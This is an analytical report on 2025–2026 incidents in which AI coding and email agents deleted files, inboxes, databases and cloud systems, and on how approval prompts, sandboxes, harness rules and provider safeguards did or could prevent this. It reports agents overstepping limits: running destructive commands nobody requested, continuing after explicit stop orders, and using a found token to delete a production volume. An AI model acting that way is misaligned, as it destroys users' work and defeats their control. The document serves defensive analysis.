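- Another had asked it to move some downloaded source code from C: to D:, and lost about 240 GB from D:. The first sign of trouble was a message from the agent that it could no longer find Git, a program it had been using minutes earlier.
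- An Australian developer had asked for no deletion at all, and lost months of work on trading software.

Most users who mention a permission mode had Full Access on, which removes the sandbox and the approval prompts. One user, who had asked Codex to remove empty folders, reported the same kind of loss "under default permissions", after an error message about the sandbox.

OpenAI's staff responded to the reports by asking for logs and the exact commands, and whether the deletions had required manual approval. Later they wrote that the team was "aware and working to improve how Codex for Windows operates", and advised continued caution with Full Access. In these replies, they did not identify a cause or confirm any individual loss. Several users could not have supplied the logs, because the deletion had also erased Codex's chat history.

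The quotation-mark error fits many of the posts, which describe sudden deletions that went far beyond the folder in question, often after a request to clean up or move something. One user, who lost neighbouring files after asking Codex to move a project folder, posted the command. It passes `rd` (short for `rmdir`) from PowerShell to `cmd` with nested quotation marks and a path full of spaces, which can easily split the path into pieces. But most of the posts don't include a command, so the evidence for this explanation is only circumstantial.

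The error cannot explain every report in the thread. In September 2026 a Mac user reported that their Documents folder had emptied on the day they installed Codex, which did not have Full Access. The session log showed no command that deleted the folder's contents, and the Trash had changed seconds before the agent ran anything. If the log is complete, the app or something else on the machine caused the loss, and approval prompts for the agent's commands could not have prevented it.

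Whether an approval prompt would have helped in the Windows cases depends on the commands Codex proposed, which are missing. Nearly anyone would have refused `rmdir /s /q C:\`, but if Codex proposed to delete a temporary folder and Windows misread the path, people who had just asked for a clean-up would have approved.

### Why the recycle bin was empty

One Windows user in the Codex thread reported that the recycle bin was empty after the loss. Windows Explorer moves deleted files to a hidden folder on the same drive, and the bin shows that folder's contents. `rmdir`, `rm` and `Remove-Item` skip this step and immediately remove the entry from the file system. The Mac's Trash works in much the same way.

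A deleted file's contents usually stay on the disk for a while, because the system marks the space as free without erasing it. Recovery programs search that space for old files, but new data can overwrite them first. Recovery is harder on solid-state drives because Windows sends the drive a TRIM command listing the blocks no longer in use, and the drive may then erase them at any time.

In the Codex thread, users with a copy elsewhere did far better than those who relied on recovery programs. One spent about six hours restoring a full backup, and the user whose path had been split at its spaces recovered the files from a network drive. The user who lost 370 GB bought an external drive for about €80 and started a recovery program, which found millions of deleted files and estimated that it would need 18 days. The user who lost 240 GB tried four programs, but nearly all the recovered files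 were corrupt.

Some posters asked OpenAI to make Codex send deleted files to the recycle bin by default, so that people could undo a deletion they had wrongly approved. This would use more disk space, because agents delete and rebuild large folders all day and files in the bin still occupy the drive. It would also work only if the agent had no other way to delete files, and an agent that can run any command can always call `rmdir`.

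### The project folder as a boundary

The user who filed the first Codex report had added one project folder to the app and expected the agent to "operate strictly within that directory". In Full Access mode, choosing a folder sets the agent's starting location but does not confine it to that folder.

In its default mode, Codex does turn the working folder into a boundary. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that OpenAI built its own sandbox because Windows had no suitable tool. Windows attaches permissions to identities, which normally stand for users and groups. OpenAI's sandbox adds an artificial identity called `sandbox-write`, which can write and delete in the working folder and any other folders the user has listed. Codex then runs each command in a restricted form, so that Windows allows a change to a file only if the account running the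 command has permission and at least one identity on the sandbox's short list does too. The same restriction applies to any program the command starts.

An approval prompt shows the path as the agent wrote it, whereas the boundary applies when the command tries to delete a particular file, after PowerShell and `cmd` have interpreted the path, correctly or not. With the boundary in place, if a request to delete a cache folder has turned into `rmdir /s /q \`, the command still runs, but Windows blocks it from deleting the user's documents. The same protection would cover `~/` in the Claude Code case.

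Full Access had switched off OpenAI's advertised sandbox in the Australian developer's case, so the developer was wrong to write that it had "clearly failed catastrophically". The report of a deletion under default permissions is more troubling. Either the sandbox let the deletion through or the user approved a command that ran outside it, and it's unclear from the post which happened.

The sandbox leaves some files exposed even when it works as designed. Its list of identities includes Everyone, a built-in group that covers all users, so the agent can presumably still change any folder that anyone may change. It can also change the project itself, so the Codex user who lost everything around `qa,comma` would have lost it in the default mode too. However, OpenAI blocks the agent from writing to `.git`, the subfolder where Git keeps a project's history, so a user can restore anything already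 committed.

A boundary also makes prompts rarer and more informative. OpenAI's documentation describes a setting in which Codex works freely in the project folder but asks before it edits files elsewhere. Requests to edit files outside the project deserve more of a user's attention than repeated requests to run the tests.

People give up this protection when it gets in their way. Wiesen writes that before OpenAI built the sandbox, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or choose Full Access. The sandbox was meant to spare them that choice. But the user who lost 240 GB had tried it and found that Codex could not create files there without running Python scripts. That user turned on Full Access and lost the data a day later.

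## December 2025 to March 2026: agents tear down cloud systems at Amazon and DataTalks.Club

A sandbox that confines an agent to one folder of a laptop does not protect systems that run elsewhere. An agent with network access and its user's cloud keys can delete remote servers and databases with one command. Two deletions of this kind became public in early 2026. At Amazon, one of the company's own agents reportedly took down a cost-tracking service in December 2025. At DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning, Claude Code deleted the whole course platform in February 2026. The DataTalks.Club case is much better documented because the person responsible wrote about it.

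### State files and the destroy command

Developers who rent servers from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) often describe the system they want in text files: a private network, two servers, a database. A tool such as Terraform then creates it. Terraform also keeps a state file, which lists everything it has created, with the provider's identifier for each item. Three commands do most of the work:

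- `terraform plan` compares the description with the state file and prints the changes needed.
- `terraform apply` makes those changes.
- `terraform destroy` deletes everything on the list.

`terraform destroy` removes whatever system is recorded in the state file in the current folder. If a developer has built a live system and a test copy from the same description, each with its own state file, running the command with the wrong file in the folder can remove the live system instead of the test copy. If the state file is missing, Terraform has no record of the existing system, so it deletes nothing and plans to build everything again.

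Before deleting, Terraform normally prints the full list and waits for the user to type "yes". The option `-auto-approve` skips the wait.

### How the course platform disappeared

Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, teaches Terraform in his courses. His post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, begins with another website, AI Shipping Labs, which he was moving to AWS with Claude Code's help. The agent advised him to give the site its own Terraform project. He instead added it to the course platform's project, which let the two share a private network and saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

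He started deploying at about 10 p.m. on 26 February 2026, from a new laptop. He had assumed the state file was in cloud storage, but it was on his old computer. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls that the plan listed about a hundred new resources to create, when he expected five or six. Claude Code was running in bypass mode, so it started applying the plan while he was still puzzling over the number. He stopped it, but by then AWS had created some duplicates of the live system.

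The clean-up then went wrong in four steps:

1. Grigorev told the agent to work out which resources were new, using AWS's command-line tool, and to delete only those. He told Rootly that he had also declared production off limits and asked to see the list first.
2. Meanwhile he packed up the Terraform folder on his old computer, copied it over and pointed the agent to it, so that it could compare the new resources with the old.
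3. The agent unpacked the archive. This replaced the new laptop's state file, which listed the duplicates, with the old one, which listed the course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
4. The agent reported that it could not finish the deletions one by one and would run `terraform destroy` instead, which would be "cleaner and simpler".

The command deleted the database, the private network, the servers, the load balancers and the machine that gave access to them. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries from every course on the platform. One table had 1,943,200 rows.

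Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, traces the loss to the set-up mistake on the new laptop. That mistake caused the duplicates, but a destroy command run with the new laptop's state file would have removed only those. The command could delete production once the correct state file was copied from the old computer.

Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because AWS took a snapshot of the database every night at 2 a.m. Then he found that the snapshots were gone too. He hadn't known that AWS by default deletes a database's automated backups along with the database. He upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill, and support staff replied in 40 minutes. They found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his account and restored the database from it 24 hours after the deletion. Until then, he had to consider that the older courses' records might be permanently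 lost.

### What he saw, and what a prompt would have added

Claude Code showed no approval prompt because it was running in bypass mode. Grigorev's timeline also describes the destructive command as "auto-approve", so Terraform did not require a "yes" either.

In both accounts, he knows the command is `terraform destroy`, has a chance to object, and thinks it is the right thing to do. In the post-mortem, the agent announces the command, and he lets it go ahead because the reasoning "looked logical". In the Rootly interview, the agent suggests it as a question, and he thinks, "Let's nuke it." The two accounts leave it unclear whether the agent waited for an answer.

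If an "ask" rule had covered `terraform destroy`, Claude Code would have stopped for approval, and Grigorev would have seen `terraform destroy -auto-approve` with a description like "Remove duplicate resources". He had already read nearly the same thing in the conversation and agreed with it, so this is one of the few cases where a person's answer to a bare confirmation request is more or less on record.

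An approval request that included Terraform's list would have had a better chance of preventing the deletion. Within the previous hour, he had caught the first mistake by noticing that a plan was far too long. But the list would have been easy to misread. The duplicates and the live system came from the same description, so a duplicate network and the real one would have appeared under the same name, with different identifiers such as `vpc-0a41` and `vpc-09c7`. The best clue would have been the list's length. He had interrupted the first run partway and the agent had since deleted some of the duplicates, so only a few items should have been left, whereas the production list was complete. Counting the items would have revealed the difference, though someone skimming at 11 p.m. might have missed it.

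The harness could also look up each item in AWS before asking for approval. If it had asked Grigorev to approve "Delete a database that is two years old and in use," he would almost certainly have refused, because that is very hard to mistake for tidying up duplicates made that evening.

He has since gone further than requiring confirmation and no longer lets the agent run Terraform commands. The agent drafts a plan, he reviews it, and he runs the commands himself.

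### Deletion protection and backups

Deletion protection is a database setting that makes AWS refuse every request to delete the database, regardless of which state file the request came from or what the person who approved it believed. Grigorev turned it on after the incident, along with a similar Terraform option, `prevent_destroy`.

AWS's setting alone would have stopped the destroy command from deleting the database, but the command could still have removed the servers around it, taking the site down without losing records. `prevent_destroy` makes Terraform stop with an error before it deletes anything. But Terraform reads that option from the text files, so an agent that removes the database's entry from those files also removes the protection.

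An agent with enough permissions can also switch off AWS's deletion protection, as Grigorev acknowledges. Even so, the setting would make a confirmation floor more useful, because developers rarely need to switch it off and the command that does so names the database. If Grigorev had been asked to approve turning off deletion protection for the course database, he would have seen that the database was at risk, which `terraform destroy` didn't show. The request would have been a weaker warning if the duplicates had included a protected database, because he would have expected such a request during the clean-up.

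Backups help only if the command that deletes the data can't delete them too. The command that deleted Grigorev's database also deleted its nightly snapshots, and in the PocketOS case the hosting company Railway deleted the backups along with the data. AWS happened to have kept a copy of Grigorev's database, but that isn't safe to rely on. He now exports the database every night to separate storage that Terraform doesn't manage and that keeps earlier versions of deleted files. He also set up a nightly test that checks whether the latest backup can be restored, by building a fresh database from it and running a simple query. None of this would have kept the site online, and restoring from a nightly backup can lose up to a day of students' work. The exports are also in the same AWS account as the platform, so an agent with broad enough keys could still reach them.

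He says the most important change was moving the state file to cloud storage, where Terraform can read it from a new laptop. This would have prevented the duplicates and so the clean-up. But because Terraform now always has the list of production resources, running `terraform destroy` in that project will always target the live system. He has since put the new site in a separate Terraform project, as the agent had advised, which protects each site from a destroy command meant for the other.

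### Amazon's Kiro: two accounts of one outage

The Amazon case became public in February 2026 through a Financial Times report. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, saying that AWS engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes in mid-December. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was down for 13 hours. The newspaper relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter and also mentioned an internal Amazon postmortem. Other employees described a second outage, involving the assistant Amazon Q Developer. A senior employee said that engineers had let the agent fix a problem "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

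Amazon published a reply that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

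Amazon has the logs and the newspaper's sources are anonymous, which would normally favour Amazon's account. But Amazon also sells Kiro, and its reply includes no timeline, commands or description of what the agent did. The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. In its published statements, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro was at work or that it deleted the environment, and it calls the outage brief without giving a length. Amazon called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the denial was about which part of the company was involved.

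Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, adds that Kiro ran a "teardown-and-replace" in CloudFormation, AWS's counterpart to Terraform. This is plausible because CloudFormation can't make every change to an existing resource. It sometimes has to build a new one and delete the old, so a small edit to the description can cause a deletion. But the detail is an outsider's reconstruction, which came from Reddit posts, comments and Amazon's blog post, according to the column that LowEndBox's *The New Reality* quotes.

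There is less evidence on the three questions here than for DataTalks.Club. Amazon says that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action". If so, the engineer had either switched the requests off or approved the deletion. The phrase "without intervention" suggests the first, but Amazon hasn't said. Nor has anyone published what a request displayed or would have displayed. If it used the words "delete and recreate the environment", it would have described the action clearly but wouldn't have shown whether customers depended on that environment. Amazon's remark about permissions bears on whether the engineer would have refused. An engineer who doesn't know that a role has access to production has little reason to fear a deletion, and may well approve one that looks like routine work on a test system.

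### Is the fault in the permissions?

Amazon argues that the cause was the engineer's role (AWS's term for a set of permissions) and not the AI. It says the role allowed too much, and that any other tool, or a person typing by hand, could have done the same damage with it.

The first two steps are sound, since narrower credentials would have stopped the deletion. Grigorev, who has no product to defend, reached a similar view, writing that the agent "shouldn't have access to the production database in the first place". *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also advises developers to keep production credentials in an account that the agent can't use. It attributes 23 of the 72 incidents in its catalogue that did real-world harm to an agent acting on the wrong target, and it puts DataTalks.Club in that category.

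That conclusion doesn't follow, though. The role permitted the deletion and the agent chose it, and Cost Explorer would have stayed up if either had been different. A person could have made the same mistake, but that doesn't show how often people do. People can hold overbroad roles for years without using the extra permissions, because they have no reason to delete anything. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures. Grigorev believes that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state file into the working folder and then run destroy, because he knows what that does. He also admits to overconfidence in his Terraform skills, so his belief deserves somewhat less weight, but the agent added the unpacking step and he missed it. However, neither deletion recurred when Wang and colleagues rebuilt the two cases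 with current models.

The argument also fits DataTalks.Club badly, because nobody there had misconfigured anything. Grigorev ran the course platform, so he had permission to delete it, and the agent was using his keys. The Financial Times reported that AWS likewise gave its AI tools the engineer's permissions, treating them as an extension of the engineer. If permissions are the cause, the remedy is to give agents narrower permissions than the people who use them. In its reply, Amazon doesn't go that far and treats the misconfigured role as one engineer's error.

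Amazon took the argument further in March 2026, after several outages of its shopping site. It said that only one of them involved AI tools, and that the cause of that one was "unrelated to AI". In the same post, it said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. That advice was surely one cause of the outage, but Amazon counted only the missing barrier that let the error spread. Nolan reports that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that CNBC said the reference was gone before the meeting to discuss them.

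By August, the Amazon team behind Kiro's servers was describing a narrower arrangement, in which an agent investigates production alarms and writes up a diagnosis, and an engineer decides what to do. Somarouthu (2026) reports in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, and that the team can put controls on the rest. An engineer could check each of those remaining calls carefully. But diagnosis suits this arrangement unusually well because it mostly involves reading data, while an agent that builds or removes systems has to make changes all the time.

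### A second person's approval

Amazon's main published remedy was mandatory peer review for production access. According to The Decoder, production changes normally required a second person's approval, but the engineers in both reported incidents didn't have to get it. The Decoder says adding the safeguard afterwards is hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim of user error. That seems unfair to Amazon, since a company would also tighten access after an ordinary human mistake.

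A colleague who wasn't in the session doesn't share its assumptions. Grigorev had spent an hour thinking about duplicates, so he took "destroy" to mean "destroy the duplicates". Someone new to the problem might have asked what was in the state file. But a reviewer who sees only `terraform destroy` knows even less than the person requesting it, so the request has to include the plan. Some teams use Atlantis, a tool that runs Terraform during code review so that colleagues see the plan before anyone applies it to production. Amazon's phrase "peer review for production access" doesn't make clear whether a colleague at AWS now checks each change or only the decision to give an engineer access.

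Review also takes time. Quinn points out that the remedy depends on experienced staff at a company that has been laying off thousands of people. A colleague with a long queue of reviews can also suffer from approval fatigue as easily as the original user. Grigorev considered Atlantis but decided against it because he works alone and would have been approving his own requests.

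## February to April 2026: standing orders that did not hold, from a deleted inbox to PocketOS

Someone who works alone, as Grigorev does, has no colleague to approve a deletion but can order the agent to wait for permission. Standing orders did not prevent data loss in two widely reported cases from early 2026. Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta, lost more than 200 emails after her order dropped out of the agent's conversation. PocketOS, a small software company, lost its production database even though the agent could still quote its rules afterwards.

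### An order that dropped out of the conversation

Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026 she was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions by chat message. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had done this for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her main inbox it began deleting emails without her approval.

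Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot. One of the agent's commands included the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a list to keep. From her phone, Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent continued until she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. TechBriefly's figure of more than 200 messages is more likely than Fortune's (2026) report that she lost the entire inbox, because the "Nuclear option" command spared recent mail. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she may have been able to recover them.

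Yue blamed compaction, which is how a harness copes with a conversation that has grown too long. A language model keeps no memory between steps. Each time it has to choose a command, the harness sends it the conversation so far, including the user's orders and the output of earlier commands. The model can take in only a limited amount of text, known as its context window. As the conversation approaches that limit, the harness

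1. has a model summarise the older part,
2. replaces the older part with the summary,
3. lets the agent continue from the summary and the latest messages.

If the window held 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and an average email took up 1,000, the harness would have to compact the conversation before the agent had read 200 emails. By then, almost all of the text would be email. A summary such as "The user wants old mail archived or deleted; 180 messages reviewed so far" would describe the work fairly well but omit the order to wait. The test inbox was presumably too small to trigger compaction, so the problem could not have appeared during the weeks of successful use.

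Compaction doesn't fully explain why the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop, because compaction mainly affects old messages and hers were the newest in the conversation. The harness may have held them back until the agent finished its current run of commands. There may also have been a competing instruction. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but wasn't sure she had found them all. Her diagnosis is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it.

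According to 3DTested's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*, one suggested remedy is to keep such orders in `MEMORY.md`, a file whose contents effectively survive compaction. That keeps the order in the text the model reads, but the order works only if the model follows it. A rule in the harness is not part of the conversation, so compaction can't remove it.

If such a rule had covered commands that trash mail, the bulk deletion would have waited for Yue's answer. The request would have included the words "trash EVERYTHING", and she would very probably have refused, since she refused three times in writing while the deletion was under way. The rule would have worked less well if the agent had trashed the messages one at a time, because she might have stopped reading the requests long before the two-hundredth.

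It is also hard for a program to check afterwards whether an agent followed an order given only in conversation. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a log of an agent's actions against promises such as "no destructive actions without permission", and pays the user if the agent broke one. The system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. Many of the violations it missed depended on facts that appeared only in free text. When the researchers changed the harness to record permissions and other security-relevant facts as structured data, detection rose to 79.8%. Each approval in their design covers one exact action, so permission to send Alice a particular email doesn't cover a changed message or another recipient. Yue's "until I tell you to" leaves much more to interpretation.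 If she had answered a list of suggestions with "looks good", the model would have had to decide whether that was permission to delete.

### PocketOS: nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Most of what is known about its data loss comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by its founder, Crane. The company was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship model until mid-April.

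The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and elsewhere in the post he calls 23 April "the day before our incident". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* also gives 24 April. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

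By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of the system where developers try out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a password or key was not the one the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. A volume is a virtual disk, and this one held the production database. The agent needed an access token to delete it, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent a single web request:

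`curl -X POST [Railway's address] -H "Authorization: Bearer [token]" -d '{"query":"mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: \"3d2c42fb-...\") }"}'`

`curl` is a standard program for sending web requests. The part after `-H` contains the token, and the part after `-d` has the instruction to delete the volume with that identifier. Nine seconds later the database was gone, along with the backups that Railway kept for the volume. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old.

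On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but PocketOS's customers, the rental businesses, had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The newest customers were still being billed through the payment company Stripe, but their accounts were missing from the restored database.

It is unclear how the agent came to use that identifier. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked whether staging and production shared the volume. The request specifies one volume and no environment. Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS's staging and production systems shared a disk, which would be a weakness in the company's set-up, or whether the agent mistook the production volume for a staging one.

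Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage. That is roughly how much time had passed when Crane published his post, and by then PocketOS was running again on the old backup, with three months of data missing. Computing reports that full recovery took two days. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April announcement of the recovery and reports that apparently all the data was restored.

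Crane told Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, "got our data restored within 30 minutes" of finding out. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that Railway attributed much of the delay to a support engineer who thought someone was already working on the ticket. So most of the weekend's disruption came from this mix-up, though the agent had made the recovery necessary.

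### What the agent's rules covered

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had "violated every principle I was given", a line many headlines used. As Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out, the reply only reads like a confession, and it explains the deletion no better than the reply Lemkin received from Replit's agent explained his.

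The reply is better evidence that the rules were still in the conversation. The agent quoted one of them at length, and Crane writes that the quoted rules match Cursor's documented instructions to the model and his own project's rules. A model is unlikely to reproduce such text unless the text is in its context. So PocketOS's orders had probably not been lost to compaction, and keeping Yue's order in a permanent file might not have been enough either.

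The quoted rule applies only to Git commands, so it is narrower than the coverage suggests. It begins "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands", and its examples are a forced push and a hard reset, which can destroy work stored in Git. Chandler leaves out this limit, reporting that the agent ignored instructions against destructive or irreversible commands. Deleting a cloud volume is not a Git command, and the agent linked the rule to the deletion only afterwards, when it argued that the deletion was far worse than a forced push.

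Any developer would understand that a rule against forced pushes implies a rule against erasing the database, but a model following the text may not. The second rule the agent quoted, never to guess, is broad enough to cover the case but hard to apply, because an agent that mistakes a production volume for a staging one may have no sign that it is guessing.

Harness rules can fail too. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement", referring to the mode that is supposed to stop the agent from making changes until the user approves. But the vendor can reproduce a bug in a harness rule and fix it for everyone, which nobody can do for a written instruction that a model follows most of the time.

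### A token with more power than its purpose

Crane blames Railway more than Cursor. He objects that one request could delete a production volume with no confirmation, that Railway kept the backups with the data, and that a token made for a minor job could do anything.

A token is a string of characters that programs use as a password. Railway carries out any request the token's permissions allow, and can't tell whether the owner, a script or an agent sent it. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses where its services appear. Crane says PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known the token could also delete volumes. He writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource.

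Abdelwahab, responding for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that tokens can be limited to one workspace or one project, and within a project to one environment. PocketOS's token had account-wide access, the broadest kind. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

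Crane was therefore wrong about environments and projects, but he seems to have been right about operations, which matter more here. The limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. A token confined to staging could not have deleted the production volume, but PocketOS presumably needed to manage the domains of its live services, which required access to production. Only a token limited to domain changes could have done that without also being able to delete the database. Railway does offer finer permissions through OAuth, a login system for third-party apps, but that is separate from the tokens users create for their own scripts.

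The two sides also disagree about the backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation, according to which wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and concludes that they were never real backups. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not the customer has set up any, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. The recovery supports him. But Crane couldn't see or restore those backups himself, so they were of no use to him until he reached the right person. Grigorev had been in the same position with AWS. Neither man had a recent copy outside his provider's control.

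Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI" that had been "granted" a token with full permissions. The word "granted" is unfair to PocketOS, since according to Railway's own post, the agent found the token on the user's machine. But PocketOS left a powerful token where an agent could read it, and Crane's long list of failures includes hardly any of his own.

Cursor and Anthropic do not seem to have commented publicly on the dispute. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company when the data was recovered. Leib asked both companies for comment and Live Science asked Anthropic, but neither article includes a reply.

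### What the harness could see

Whether Cursor should have asked for approval depends on PocketOS's settings, which Crane doesn't give. Cursor's *Terminal*, as it stood in May 2026, describes a default sandbox that blocks commands from accessing the network. If the user enables access, commands can reach only a list of common domains, which doesn't include Railway's. When the sandbox blocks a command, the user can skip it, run it outside the sandbox, or add it to an allowlist so it runs without approval in future. Under those settings, the request to Railway would have failed and someone would have had to decide what to do next.

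If nobody saw such a prompt, PocketOS may have been using Run Everything mode, which Cursor's *Agent Security* tells users never to use. Alternatively, somebody may have put `curl` on the allowlist weeks earlier, perhaps to let the agent check whether a web page was loading, or the default may have been different in April. Crane criticizes Cursor's guardrails at length, but without knowing the settings, readers cannot tell whether the guardrails failed or were off.

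Cursor's default settings would have stopped this command because it used the network, not because it deleted anything. A confirmation floor would have had to recognise the request as a deletion, which is difficult in this case.

Many web services use a separate method, `DELETE`, for requests that delete something, and a harness could watch for it. Railway's interface uses GraphQL, a format in which programs normally send every request to the same address and describe what they want in the body. A request to read the volume's name could look like this (an invented example):

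`curl -X POST [Railway's address] -H "Authorization: Bearer [token]" -d '{"query":"query { volume(id: \"3d2c42fb-...\") { name } }"}'`

The program, method, address and token are the same as in the request that deleted the database. Only the text inside the braces differs, and to interpret it the harness would need rules covering the API commands of Railway and every other service its users connect to.

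A simple search for "delete" would have caught `volumeDelete`. It would also flag harmless requests, such as deleting an old domain, and miss the same operation on services that call it "destroy", "purge" or "reset". Sending the request from a Python script would hide it from the search, just as a script can hide an `rm`. Cursor's File-Deletion Protection would not have applied, because the agent deleted no file on the developer's computer.

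Cursor could have stopped the agent earlier, when it opened the file containing the token. But Cursor lets agents read files without approval, since they could hardly work otherwise, and users have to list any files they want to hide. In October 2026 Cursor added an optional mode that makes the agent ask before reading anything outside the project folder. That would have helped PocketOS only if the file was outside the folder, and Crane doesn't say whether it was.

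### Three places to ask

A confirmation request can come from the model, the harness or the service that carries out the action, and the outcome for PocketOS would have been different with each.

The model can stop and ask in the conversation, as both Yue and Crane expected. This needs no list of dangerous commands, and a model that understands `volumeDelete` can recognise a danger that no fixed rule describes. But the model asks only if it considers the action risky, and it bases the question on its own understanding. If the agent really believed it was dealing with staging, it would have asked something like "May I delete the staging volume to clear the credential mismatch?" Crane could reasonably have said yes, because staging data is usually expendable and the question would have repeated the agent's mistake.

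A rule in the harness triggers an approval request regardless of the model's assessment, provided the rule covers the command. Crane would then have seen the command, including the word `volumeDelete`. If he had read it, he would probably have refused, because a deletion is out of place in a task about credentials, and he could have noticed that without knowing which volume it was. But the prompt would not have shown that `3d2c42fb` was the production database. If the agent had described it as the staging volume, nothing on the screen would have contradicted that.

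Railway was in the best position to describe the action because it could look up the volume's name, its environment and the service using it. A request from Railway could have read "Delete the volume attached to your production database?", and Crane would very likely have refused. The request would also have appeared whichever agent, harness or script sent the command, and whether or not Cursor was in Run Everything mode.

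Crane complains that Railway never asked anyone to type DELETE, but the agent sent its request through an API (an interface for other programs), which has no screen where Railway could show a person that question. If Railway had replied "send the request again with the word DELETE", the agent could have done so in a second, just as an agent can answer Drizzle's warning about lost tables. Crane therefore wants a confirmation that "cannot be auto-completed by an agent", such as an email or text message to the account's owner. Email would be a poor choice for someone like Yue, whose agent could open the inbox and click the link.

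Legitimate scripts would also have to wait for confirmation. Abdelwahab writes that automated testing and deployment systems have always relied on Railway to carry out authenticated requests immediately. A script that creates and removes a temporary database for every test would hang until someone responded by phone. Railway could require confirmation only for production volumes, which people seldom delete.

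A provider can only ask for confirmation of operations it carries out itself. If the agent had found the database's password instead of the token, it could have connected and run `DROP TABLE`, and Railway would have seen this as ordinary traffic between a program and a database. At Replit, one company ran the agent, the harness and the database, so it could have asked for confirmation at any of those levels. PocketOS depended on three companies, and each could point to a safeguard that was another's responsibility.

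### Railway's answer: a delay instead of a question

Railway made volume deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, but did not add a confirmation. According to a reply to sungkhum in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, volumes deleted through the dashboard had long had this grace period. The agent's API request bypassed it. Railway also delays deleting the backups.

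With delayed deletion, nobody has to read or understand a request before the command runs, and scripts keep working as before. PocketOS would probably still have gone offline, but Crane noticed the loss almost immediately. He says he contacted Railway within ten minutes, so he could have undone the deletion himself that afternoon. A two-day grace period gives less protection to data that people rarely look at. If an agent deletes an archive on a Friday afternoon, the period ends on Sunday afternoon, before anyone is back at work.

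The other measures in Abdelwahab's post would have made less difference. Railway promised to make the scope of each token clearer but announced no tokens limited to specific operations. Cooper promoted a product called Guardrails, which lets administrators disable certain actions for other team members. The product's two policies at the time restricted public domains and public network connections, but not deletions.

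Railway also steers customers towards its MCP server, a gateway that gives agents a fixed set of tools and short-lived access to the projects the user selects. The gateway removes the need to keep a token on the computer. But Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible "for an agent to go rogue" is too strong, because an agent that finds an old token can still send requests directly to the API, as PocketOS's agent did.

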